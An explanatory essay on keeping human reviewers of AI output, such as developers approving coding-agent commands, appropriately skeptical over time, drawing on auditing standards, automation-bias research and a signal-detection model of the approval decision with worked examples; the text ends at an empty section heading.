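# Sustaining calibrated skepticism in people who review AI output over long periods

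## What it means to review AI work with calibrated skepticism

Calibrated skepticism in reviewing AI work is doubt that matches how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A reviewer who has it stops defective work without wasting effort on sound work. Reviewers must approve a piece of AI output, such as a block of code, a diagnosis, or a command that an AI agent is about to run, before anyone relies on it. (An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions.) Many reviewers do this hundreds of times a week, and their scrutiny tends to weaken as the approvals pile up. Accounting researchers have spent decades studying a similar weakness in financial auditors, whose job is similar.

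### A developer and an auditor

A developer who uses a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex describes a task in plain English, and as the agent works, it periodically asks her permission to run a command, change a file or download a package. At nine in the morning, she might read the first requests in full. By eleven, she might look only at the name of the command, and after lunch, she might have seen so many similar requests that she approves them before reading them. Software developers described habits like these in *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview and survey study by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026). One complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another, who did read the requests before answering, said that doing so was exhausting.

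Reading an approval prompt carefully would not always help a reviewer, because the prompt typically shows a command but not what it will do to her files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but by approving it she also approves whatever code is in the script, which she has not seen. Some users give up on the prompts and switch on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking.

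An auditor is an accountant who examines a company's financial statements and reports whether they are fair. Suppose one is in her fifth year with the same client. For four years the finance director has answered her questions promptly, and every invoice she traced led to a real sale. This year revenue jumps in December, and the director explains that a large customer ordered early. The auditor could ask for the shipping records and write to the customer, but after four good years she is inclined to note the explanation and move on.

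The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors follow in much of the world outside the United States, changed a sentence that bears on her position. Its fraud standard used to require auditors to stay skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty. The board dropped that phrase from the version it issued in July 2025, which applies to financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. According to the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), mentioning past experience might itself undermine skepticism, and auditors should bring a "fresh pair of eyes" to each audit.

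Both women feel inclined to approve what they review, but their situations differ. The auditor makes a modest number of large judgments over several months about people who may have a motive to mislead her, while the developer makes a great many small judgments in a day about a machine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, also requires the auditor to be independent of the company she audits under its general standard, *AS 1000*. Nobody requires the developer to be independent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is often also its overseer, so she checks the work while wanting it finished.

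### Who reviews, and what they approve

Developers are the most visible reviewers of AI output in late 2026, but doctors also read an AI system's analysis of a scan before they sign a report. Lawyers check briefs that a model drafted, and analysts check AI-generated summaries and forecasts. Some organizations employ dedicated approvers, who spend the working day accepting or rejecting what an AI system proposes to send, pay or publish. In some fields the law requires a human overseer.

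The timing of a review matters as much as the reviewer's profession. A reviewer of finished work sees the whole result and can test it by running the code or looking up the cited case, but she is too late to prevent harm done along the way, such as a deleted file. Reviewing a plan lets her stop a bad approach early, provided that the agent then follows the plan. Approving a single action just before it runs is her last chance to prevent an irreversible step, but she sees only that action and has to remember the task it belongs to. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design proposal for software that runs on agents, reserves human review for cases where a person's judgment makes a material difference, such as high-stakes actions and unclear instructions, and lets routine work proceed without it.

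### What auditors mean by skepticism

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which means a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of evidence. The IAASB definition adds alertness to conditions that may indicate a misstatement, which is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure, whether caused by error or fraud. Under the more detailed PCAOB definition, the auditor weighs evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it, and does not settle for less than persuasive evidence. She considers possible bias in management and in herself, and assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

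Researchers distinguish trait skepticism, a lasting disposition to doubt, from state skepticism, which is doubt prompted by the current situation. An employer can look for the trait when hiring, while deadlines and instructions affect the state. Researchers also distinguish skeptical judgment, which is seeing that something may be wrong, from skeptical action, which is doing something about it. An auditor who finds the December sales odd has made a skeptical judgment, but the accounts are no safer until she acts on it, for example by asking for the shipping records.

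The rule against assuming honesty or dishonesty reflects what accounting scholars call the neutral view, in which the auditor assumes nothing either way and lets the evidence decide. The rival reading is presumptive doubt, in which the auditor treats an assertion as something that may be wrong until the evidence shows otherwise. The two readings can lead to different decisions when evidence is thin. Suppose the finance director produces an email in which the customer mentions the early order. An auditor who takes the neutral view has one piece of support and nothing against it, so she leans toward acceptance. Her colleague who starts from presumptive doubt keeps looking, because the email doesn't rule out that the sale belongs in January.

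The standards contain some of both views. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors accept evidence that is less than persuasive, which puts a burden of proof on the assertion, but the same list forbids any presumption about honesty. The IAASB now requires auditors to design their response to fraud risks without favoring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that may contradict it, which is the neutral view. Yet the same revision removed a sentence from the fraud standard that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The general principle remains in ISA 200, the board's standard on an auditor's overall objectives.

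The developer has the same choice. On the neutral view, she doesn't trust the agent's code more because its summary is confident, or less because a machine wrote it. On presumptive doubt, she treats the code as broken until tests or her own reading show that it works. That is sensible for a change to the payment system, but she could not keep it up for every prompt in a day.

Regulators tend to notice when auditors are too trusting, but not when they are too skeptical. Their inspectors open the file after the audit is over and look for questions that the auditor should have asked. A misstatement that she missed may surface later, along with investors' losses. An unnecessary request for documents increases the bill and irritates the client, but gives an inspector little to write up. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement of October 2022, the US Securities and Exchange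 Commission (SEC) noted that PCAOB inspections consistently find areas of concern in auditors' care and skepticism, meaning that auditors show too little of them.

Auditors may face criticism from regulators for skipping a check, but also from their own supervisors for investigating and finding nothing. A supervisor sees the hours an investigation took and may consider them wasted if it found no problem. Accounting researchers call this the outcome effect, which means judging the decision to investigate by whether it found a problem rather than by whether it was reasonable.

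### Automation bias, complacency and approval fatigue

Psychologists call one kind of weak checking automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues that identifies two resulting errors. A commission error is following wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

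A spell-checker can cause both commission and omission errors. A writer who accepts its wrong correction of an unusual surname makes a commission error. If she types "form" for "from" and sends the letter because she sees no red underline, she makes an omission error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the clinical versions, in which a psychologist follows incorrect AI advice despite contrary information about the patient, or fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Omission errors are hard to design a review process for, because the reviewer has nothing on the screen to disagree with.

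Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less often than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a shopper who has never found a mistake on a supermarket receipt may stop reading her receipts. That is reasonable if the till errs once in ten thousand purchases, by a few cents, but probably complacent if the shop has just changed its prices. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* associates complacency with a system that has generally been reliable and a clinician juggling several tasks at the end of a shift.

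Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, as when people accept a website's cookie notice without reading it. It resembles complacency, and a reviewer's log of quick approvals could reflect either one. But complacency develops from a good record, while fatigue develops from the number of requests. Each can therefore occur without the other, as when a developer tires of prompts from an agent she knows to be unreliable, or an auditor grows complacent about a client she visits once a year.

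### Why more doubt is the wrong goal

Telling a lax reviewer to be more skeptical makes her reject more work, but it does not by itself make her better at distinguishing defective work from sound work. Suppose an agent produces 200 changes in a week and 4 of them are defective. A reviewer who approves everything is right about 196 changes but catches no defects. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate (the share of defective items that a reviewer detects), but she also raises 196 false alarms (sound items that a reviewer rejects or sends back), and her team gains nothing from the agent. Telling the first reviewer to doubt more moves her some way toward the second.

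Asking reviewers to check more can even lower the share of problems they catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imagined guards, filters that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One guard sends its reviewer five requests, and she reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is approving them out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The second guard provides more oversight but a worse outcome because each request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. The example doesn't show how many requests are too many, since how quickly attention runs out is an empirical question.

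Calibration is the better aim because it helps reviewers decide where to put in more effort and where to put in less. The right amount of doubt depends on how likely an item is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do, and a simple model can make this relation exact. A reviewer can glance at an agent's request to read a file in the project folder, but should stop and examine a request to delete a folder outside the project, even if the agent has never made a bad one. Doubt should fall when a tool has proved reliable on a particular kind of task, and rise again when the vendor replaces the underlying model or the work becomes unfamiliar.

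Calibrating skepticism is hard because a reviewer seldom learns the true error rate. The defects she misses may stay hidden for months or for good, so a long stretch without finding any can mean that the agent is reliable or that she has stopped looking. Seeded errors can help distinguish the two. These are known defects that someone places among real items to measure or maintain the reviewer's attention. If she finds four out of ten, she can estimate how often she misses defects of that kind, which she couldn't do from a count of her approvals.

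### Willingness, attention and skill

When scrutiny weakens, reviewers may have become less attentive, less willing to doubt or to act on their doubts, or less able to recognize errors. Suppose an AI agent requests permission to delete a folder that holds the only copy of last year's records. One developer sees the word "delete", assumes the agent is clearing temporary files as usual, and approves. She would have objected had she read the rest of the line. Her colleague reads the whole line and feels uneasy, but he doesn't object because he supposes the agent has its reasons and he doesn't want to hold up the release. A junior developer reads the line carefully and is ready to refuse, but she lacks the skill to recognize that the path leads outside the project.

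The log records three identical approvals, but each needs a different remedy. Fewer prompts or a rest may help the reviewer whose attention has lapsed. They will do little for the colleague who fears delaying the release, because his problem is what his team rewards. A reminder to be skeptical could make the junior developer a worse reviewer, because without the skill to judge the work, she would reject sound work and still see nothing wrong with the bad command.

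Auditing regulators distinguish competence from skepticism. The PCAOB covers competence in separate paragraphs before it discusses skepticism, and PCAOB staff remind auditors that they need industry expertise and knowledge of the company to apply skepticism effectively. Automation is another reason to monitor skill closely. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. A developer who no longer writes code may remain willing to question it but slowly lose the ability to see what is wrong with it.

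### Kinds of evidence

No single method captures all of this. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, such as how much checking helps at a given error rate, but not what real reviewers do. Questionnaires can measure a disposition to doubt, but that disposition may not show up in behavior. Experiments on auditors can establish causes because the researcher randomly assigns some of them to work under a tight deadline, but an invented case that takes an hour is a poor substitute for a five-year relationship. Records of real audits span years and involve real money, but companies that keep an auditor for a decade may differ from those that change, and the data omit misstatements that nobody ever found.

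Laboratory studies of people who monitor machines let the experimenter set how often the machine fails, but the tasks are usually simpler than reading code or a legal brief. Experiments on reviewers of AI output use more realistic material, but mostly over short periods and sometimes with AI models that have since been replaced. Workplace logs record huge numbers of approvals but rarely show which were mistakes. Interviews and surveys can reveal reviewers' reasons for their decisions, but only as far as reviewers know and admit them. Salerno and colleagues suspect that their respondents understate how much less careful they have become.

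## How much doubt is right: a model of the approval decision

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how people make decisions from unclear evidence. Psychologists proposed it for studying the senses, for example to explain how a listener judges whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI and must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. A reviewer who knows how often the AI errs and how much harm an error does can use the theory to calculate exactly how suspicious she should be.

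### Sensitivity and the criterion

In this model, each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, which falls on a single scale. Defective items tend to land higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound code looks strange and some broken code looks tidy. In the simplest version of the theory, each group's impressions follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. At a d' of zero, the reviewer's suspicion doesn't help her tell defective items from sound ones. At 1.5, a randomly chosen defective item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about 86% of the time.

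The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer sends an item back instead of approving it. Lowering it lets her catch more defects, but also makes her send back more sound items. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, stress that a person with a given sensitivity cannot reduce her misses without raising more false alarms. In these terms, a reminder to be skeptical lowers a reviewer's criterion but does not by itself raise her sensitivity (d').

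### The threshold for objecting

The best criterion depends on p, the share of items that are defective, and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose an item looks suspicious to a certain degree. Its likelihood ratio is the number of times more common that degree of suspicion is among defective items than among sound ones. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by p / (1 − p), the odds of a defect before she reads, gives the odds of a defect after she has read. She should object when the expected cost of approving is greater than the expected cost of objecting, which happens when

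likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost here is the loss compared with making the right decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule to design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. It describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

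For example, a reviewer might have a d' of 1.5. A false alarm wastes half an hour of her team's time on needless rework, and a miss wastes 100 hours, 200 times as much. If 1% of the items are defective, the threshold is 99/200, or about 0.5. She should therefore object even to some items that look more like sound work than defective work. At this threshold she catches about 89% of the defects and sends back about 39% of the sound items. That is a lot of rework, but it takes less time than the misses it prevents would have.

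Suppose the vendor releases a better model and only 0.1% of the items are defective. The threshold rises to 999/200, or about 5. At this new criterion, she catches about 37% of defects and sends back about 3% of sound items. Her catch rate has more than halved, but this is the right response to the lower defect rate. In 10,000 items, she now misses about 6 defects instead of about 11, and sends back about 340 sound items instead of about 3,900. Had she kept her old criterion, she would have missed only about one defect, but the false alarms would have made the total loss from her reviewing twice that of approving everything unread.

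Higher stakes have the opposite effect, as some further cases with the same d' show:

| Share of items defective | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Best catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.5 | 89% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 37% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.5 | 89% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 78% |

If an agent makes a tenth as many errors and the company responds by giving it work in which a missed error does ten times as much harm, reviewers should be as suspicious as before. When commands could wipe out a customer database, a reviewer might reasonably question most of them, even if the agent errs only once in a thousand times.

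Reviewers are unlikely to find these thresholds by instinct. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their criterion when experimenters vary the payoffs in a detection task. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Under the model, some of those extra misses could be a sensible response to rarity.

### Telling a shifted criterion from lost sensitivity

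A fall in the catch rate can mean that the reviewer now demands more evidence before she objects, or that she has become worse at distinguishing defective work from sound work. Her false-alarm rate helps to separate the two explanations. Sensitivity is

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reviewer who moved from catching 89% with 39% false alarms to catching 37% with 3% had a d' of 1.5 both times. Only her criterion moved. Suppose a colleague's catch rate also drops to 37%, but his false-alarm rate stays at 39%. His d' is about zero, and he could do as well by rejecting items at random.

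A manager can't infer either quantity from an approval rate. As the share of defective items fell from 1% to 0.1%, the first reviewer's approvals rose from 61% to almost 97%, which she could easily mistake for rubber-stamping. Someone who sends back every twenty-ninth item without reading anything also approves almost 97%, but he catches only about 3% of the defects. To tell these two reviewers apart, the manager needs some items she already knows to be sound or defective, such as seeded errors.

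She also needs to count how many sound items get rejected. Peh and colleagues point out that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so they recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. A reviewer who catches all four errors in a small test has a catch rate of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite d'. The usual correction adds half a catch to her score and one item to the total, which makes her rate 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

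The same distinction can turn a vague worry about AI systems into competing predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) concerns language models that oversee another system's recommendations and can see a trace of the steps behind each one. If an elaborate trace makes the overseer gullible, d' should fall and more planted errors should get through. If the extra steps instead give the overseer more to doubt, the criterion should shift toward rejection and false alarms should rise, but d' need not change.

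Readers comparing such studies have to check what each one counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice, so a person who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Counting the rejection of wrong advice as a hit instead would leave d' unchanged but reverse the sign of the criterion. The paper also calculates its rates only from cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's, which leaves out any mistake the two shared.

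Even a correctly calculated d' can understate a reviewer's skill. Suppose the reviewer at the 1% error rate gets tired and reads only every other item, approving the rest unread. Her catch rate falls to 44% and her false-alarm rate to 19%, for a d' of about 0.7. She seems to have lost half her ability, though she still judges the items she reads as well as before. A shifting criterion has a similar effect. The standard theory assumes that the criterion stays fixed, but *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) refers to mounting evidence that people adjust it as the task changes. If a reviewer spends half her week at each of the two criteria in the worked example, her pooled figures give a d' of about 1.1, although it was 1.5 throughout. An analyst who pools a month of approvals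 could therefore mistake changes in her caution for a loss of skill.

### When a check is worth its cost

So far the calculation has treated reading as free. Lynn and colleagues work out the expected value of a criterion by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Comparing that figure with the value of approving an item unread shows whether the reviewer should look at it at all. A check pays when

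p × catch rate × cost of a miss > cost of the check

The cost of the check includes the time she spends reading and the false alarms that her reading leads to.

With 1% of items defective, a check saves an average of 53 minutes per item (1% × 89% × 100 hours). False alarms use up almost 12 of those minutes, so reading is worthwhile if it takes less than about 42 minutes. With 0.1% defective, the check saves a little over 2 minutes and false alarms use up one of them, which leaves about 73 seconds for reading. A careful five-minute reading is therefore well worth the reviewer's time at the 1% rate but not at 0.1%. The tenfold drop in the error rate cuts the time worth spending by a factor of more than thirty, because she also catches a smaller share of the remaining defects.

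These are averages, so a five-minute reading may still be worthwhile for an item where a miss would do far more harm. Her team can also make each reading more productive. If showing her the test results alongside the code raised her d' from 1.5 to 2.5, her best catch rate at the 0.1% error rate would be about 73%, with false alarms still at 3%. A reading would then be worth up to three and a half minutes of her time.

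### Is a reviewer who checks less complacent?

Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, so a missed error alone does not prove it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about people who supervise automated systems. An operator with several jobs has to divide her attention, and she should rarely look at a machine that rarely fails. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To prove that she was complacent, an investigator has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. In the worked example, the reviewer who follows the best possible rule at the 0.1% error rate still misses 63% of the defects.

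Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". This applies well to a developer whose coding agent asks her to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day. If most of those checks are not worth the time and attention they take, the fault lies with whoever decided the agent should ask.

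Whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on which model of good monitoring the investigator chooses. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a cost model for a flight simulation in which people performed several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above a check loses value as errors become rarer. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it at a higher cost than necessary, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the paper treats as inconsistent with complacency.

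A more practical reply to Moray and Inagaki is that reviewers can rarely make this calculation, because they don't know p. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, so some may have reacted to a change they could not name. Still, most could not have justified checking less by citing the system's error rate, since they hadn't noticed it rise.

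The error rate can also change without any visible sign. Peh and colleagues ran a commercial model repeatedly on the same workplace task and counted how often it left in a fault that a careful person would remove. When they pasted in the whole task at once, adding six facts to its materials cut the rate from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10, though the facts made no difference to the human part of the work. When they pasted the task in pieces, the model never removed the fault. A new model version can change the rate again, and a reviewer's experience with the old version may then be of little use.

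A reviewer learns the true error rate only slowly from her own catches. If she handles 200 items a week at the 0.1% error rate and follows the best rule, she catches a defect about once every 13 weeks, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Her misses may stay hidden, whereas a false alarm usually brings a quick complaint from whoever had to redo the work. That imbalance encourages her to object less, whatever the true error rate is.

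The problem is worse when disasters are rare, because an unsafe shortcut then usually works. The Aerossurance article recounts a near miss on a British railway line near Doncaster in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from their work site in the morning without arranging for trains to stop, and nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. The morning walk was their only feedback, and it was almost worthless as evidence about a danger that might appear once in a thousand walks.

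Reduced checking can also be rational for the reviewer and bad for everyone else. If a developer bears the full loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, the ratio of miss loss to false-alarm loss is 20 for her instead of 200. At the 1% error rate, it is then in her interest to catch only about 37% of the defects, the same share as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

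Moray and Inagaki are right that a miss, or a drop in checking, does not show that a reviewer has been careless. But a reviewer who doesn't know the error rate should not assume the lower figure just because she has seen few errors. Suppose she thinks that 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. Under the rule, she should use the average, 0.55%, which gives a threshold of about 0.9, a catch rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. These results are much closer to the suspicious setting than to the relaxed one, because too little doubt does more harm than too much in this example. Over 10,000 items, treating a 1% error rate as 0.1% adds a loss equivalent to about 6,800 false alarms, and the opposite mistake adds about 2,500.

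## How skepticism is measured

The signal detection model requires a reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Accounting researchers can rarely calculate either for real audits, because nobody can count the misstatements that everyone missed. They have mostly measured skepticism in other ways, such as personality questionnaires, risk ratings, and counts of what auditors notice or ask for.

### Nelson's model

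The accounting researcher Mark Nelson published a model in 2009 that sets out what there is to measure. In this model, an auditor examines evidence, and her knowledge, traits and incentives influence how she interprets it. She may then form a skeptical judgment, such as a high estimate of the risk that a figure is wrong. Nolder and Kadous (2018) point out in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* that the same influences affect how likely she is to turn that judgment into a skeptical action.

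An auditor whose client reported a jump in December sales might be slow by nature to accept explanations and know that the shipping date can decide which year a sale belongs to. If she had already used up her budgeted hours, a personality questionnaire and her rating of the risk would both still identify her as a skeptic, but her file would show no extra work.

### Hurtt's trait scale

Kathy Hurtt, an accounting researcher, developed the questionnaire that most studies of trait skepticism use. In the version she published in 2010, respondents rate 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Eight statements are scored in reverse, and totals can range from 30 to 180. Hurtt derived six characteristics of a skeptic from philosophy, auditing standards and earlier research. The sample statements below come from *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship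 to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009), which prints the whole scale.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning mind | Wanting reasons or proof | "I frequently question things that I see or hear" |
| Suspension of judgment | Waiting for enough information | "I take my time when making decisions" |
| Search for knowledge | Curiosity | "I think that learning is exciting" |
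| Interpersonal understanding | Interest in people's motives | "I like to understand the reason for other peoples' behavior" |
| Self-determination | Deciding for oneself whether the evidence is enough | "It is easy for other people to convince me" (counts in reverse) |
| Self-confidence | Courage to act on the evidence | "I have confidence in myself" |

People answer the scale consistently. Khan and Oczkowski (2021), in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, collected 35 studies that used it and found an average Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85. This statistic measures how well a person's answers to different items agree, and its maximum is 1. Hurtt also found that people who took the scale twice got similar scores. Quadackers grouped the statements that Dutch auditors tended to answer alike and found almost the same groups as Hurtt.

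Consistent answers do not prove that Hurtt's scale measures skepticism. In Hurtt's own samples, professionals scored higher than students, as expected, averaging 138.6 against 132.7. But in a 2018 American study that Khan and Oczkowski list, experienced audit staff averaged 131.2, while undergraduates averaged 139.5 and graduate students 146.1. Those students may have been more skeptical than the auditors, or they may just have been keener on learning.

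### Distrust as a measure of doubt

Hurtt's scale suits the neutral view of skepticism, since a person can score highly without expecting anyone to lie. To measure presumptive doubt, researchers often reverse the scores on a trust questionnaire that the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1967, so the least trusting people count as the most skeptical. Respondents rate 25 statements from 1 to 5. Few have much to do with auditing. For example, one is "Most salesmen are honest in describing their products", and others concern campaign promises, fixed sports contests and the United Nations.

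Quadackers tested both scales, along with two other personality questionnaires, on 376 auditors from the four largest firms in the Netherlands. The auditors read about a medical products company whose gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the cost of the goods, had risen from about 33% to 36% after barely moving for five years. The finance chief said the company was selling more of its most profitable instruments. The auditors estimated how likely this was to explain nearly all the rise, and they listed other explanations, some of which involved errors in the accounts. They also rated the likelihood of fraud and budgeted hours for testing the sales account, which had taken 100 hours the year before. About half read that the managers were cautious and followed strict internal controls. The others read that the managers were aggressive, earned bonuses based on profit and sometimes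 let the controls slip.

Less trusting auditors found the finance chief's explanation less credible and thought fraud more likely. Auditors with high Hurtt scores listed more possible errors. They also seemed to budget more hours, though the evidence for this was weaker. Trust, alone or in combination with the strength of the controls, was related to five of the six measures that Quadackers used, while Hurtt's scale was related to two. The comparison somewhat favored the trust scale, because 291 auditors completed it and only 181 completed Hurtt's, so a weak effect of trust was easier to detect.

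Personality also had a modest effect compared with the situation. An auditor who scored ten points lower on trust rated fraud about ten percentage points more likely when controls were weak, and about three percentage points more likely when they were strong. Weak controls by themselves raised the fraud rating of an auditor with average trust by about 23 percentage points.

Some results contradicted the idea that distrust makes a good auditor. When controls were strong, less trusting auditors listed fewer possible errors than trusting ones, perhaps because they concentrated on a few and gave each more weight. Partners, the most senior auditors, had the highest trust scores but made the most skeptical judgments. Quadackers suggests that their greater experience and knowledge might explain this. If so, a firm that hired for distrust could turn away some people who would have become its most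 skeptical partners.

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two scales among 96 auditors from one firm. The inverted trust scale predicted skeptical judgments better than Hurtt's did, particularly when the controls were weak. Auditing standards call for more skepticism where risk is higher, so the researchers took the result as support for presumptive doubt. The study is probably not a second, independent test, because Khan and Oczkowski's summary lists 25 partners, 41 managers and 27 senior auditors in this group, exactly the numbers Quadackers reported for one of the four firms in 2009.

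### How well trait scores predict behavior

In a 2013 review, Hurtt and colleagues found that the link between trait scores and skeptical behavior was positive in some studies, negative in others, and sometimes too weak to detect. Khan and Oczkowski later pooled 72 correlations from 14 studies, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The average correlation was 0.106, on a scale where 0 means that trait scores did not predict behavior at all and 1 means that they predicted it perfectly. Trait scores therefore accounted for only about 1% of the variation in behavior. Seventeen of the correlations were negative. After correcting for publication bias, which arises because positive results are easier to publish, Khan and Oczkowski found no statistically significant link.

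Inconsistent answers to the questionnaires explain little of this weak link, since correcting for them raised the average only to 0.118. A better defense of the scales is that the pooled studies measured very different things. Some related trait scores to auditors' judgments about a client, and others to auditors' pay or to how unethical students thought it was for managers to manipulate profits. There is little reason to expect skepticism to raise an auditor's pay, so the average may understate the link in tasks where skepticism matters.

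The link was stronger among recent graduates than among experienced auditors, and weaker in low-risk cases. It was also weaker in studies that used the inverted trust scale than in those that used other measures, which is hard to reconcile with what Quadackers and his colleagues found. Neither scale looks reliable enough for selecting individual reviewers.

### Measuring skepticism in the situation

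Nolder and Kadous think the statements on trait scales are too general. An auditor who agrees that learning is exciting will not necessarily ask for another document on a particular audit. The psychologist Icek Ajzen argued that a disposition is more likely to show in behavior when the two are equally specific, and Nolder and Kadous apply this principle to skepticism.

One alternative is a questionnaire about the auditor's present state of mind, such as the scale Robinson (2011) developed in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Goal Framing and Time Pressure*. A trait item might concern how long someone usually takes over decisions, whereas a state item would concern the decision she is making now. Robinson found that both trait and state skepticism influenced skeptical behavior, and that state scores were lower under time pressure, an effect that trait scales are not meant to detect.

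In a later study by Robinson and colleagues, summarized in the International Federation of Accountants' *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, auditors with low trait skepticism increased their skeptical behavior more than those with high trait skepticism when risk rose. In the 2009 Dutch experiment, by contrast, the less trusting auditors reacted more strongly to weak controls. The studies used different measures of disposition, and together they give managers no simple rule about who will respond best to risk. State questionnaires also depend on self-reports, and answering questions about alertness may make an auditor more alert than usual.

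Nolder and Kadous prefer to measure skepticism as a mindset and an attitude. A mindset is a way of processing information, and it shows in what the auditor does. In a deliberative mindset, she weighs both sides and notices information that nobody told her to look for. In an implemental mindset, she focuses on finishing the task and tends to favor evidence that lets her finish. A researcher can count how many planted warning signs she finds, compare the time she spends on evidence for and against management's claim, or check whether she reads the most informative documents first or reads everything in the order it arrives.

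An attitude consists of beliefs and feelings about something specific, such as this year's revenue. A researcher might ask an auditor how likely the revenue figure is to be wrong and how worried she is about it. Nolder and Kadous cite research showing that when beliefs and feelings conflict, feelings tend to guide behavior. An auditor who rates a risk as low but still worries about it may well ask for more evidence.

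They also warn against relying on risk ratings alone. An auditor may rate a risk as high out of vague unease and have no idea which test would settle the matter. Her explanation of the rating can show whether she has identified a problem she could investigate. Their paper proposes these measures, many of them from earlier experiments, but does not test whether they predict who will find a misstatement.

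Counting the inconsistencies people notice tests them against a known right answer, but the result depends on the kind of error counted. Quadackers describes an experiment by Hurtt and colleagues in which auditors with higher skepticism scores found more contradictions in audit files but fewer mechanical errors. If the researchers had counted only contradictions, the more skeptical auditors would have seemed better at checking overall.

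### More evidence is not better calibration

Most of these measures count more doubt as more skepticism. Auditors in the Dutch experiment budgeted an average of about 130 hours, 30 more than the previous year. Quadackers acknowledges that the case had no correct answer, so there is no way to tell whether the extra hours were warranted.

A poorly calibrated auditor can even have the higher total. Suppose one audit in five looks suspicious. An auditor who adds 30 hours to every audit seems more skeptical than a colleague who adds 60 hours to each suspicious audit and none to the rest, because the colleague adds only 12 hours on average. Yet the colleague gives the suspicious audits twice as much extra time and wastes none on the others.

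Comparing how people respond to risky and safe cases is more informative. In the Dutch experiment, weak controls led auditors to budget roughly 7 to 15 more hours, depending on which questionnaires they had completed. They added work where it was needed, but the experiment could not show whether they added the right amount.

Nolder and Kadous note that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a judgment worse, and that encouraging auditors to demand more evidence may raise costs without improving audits. They still treat a longer search as usually more skeptical, because deadlines keep most searches short. That is reasonable for auditors who search too little, but Nolder and Kadous do not try to establish how much skepticism would be best.

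### Regulators and hindsight

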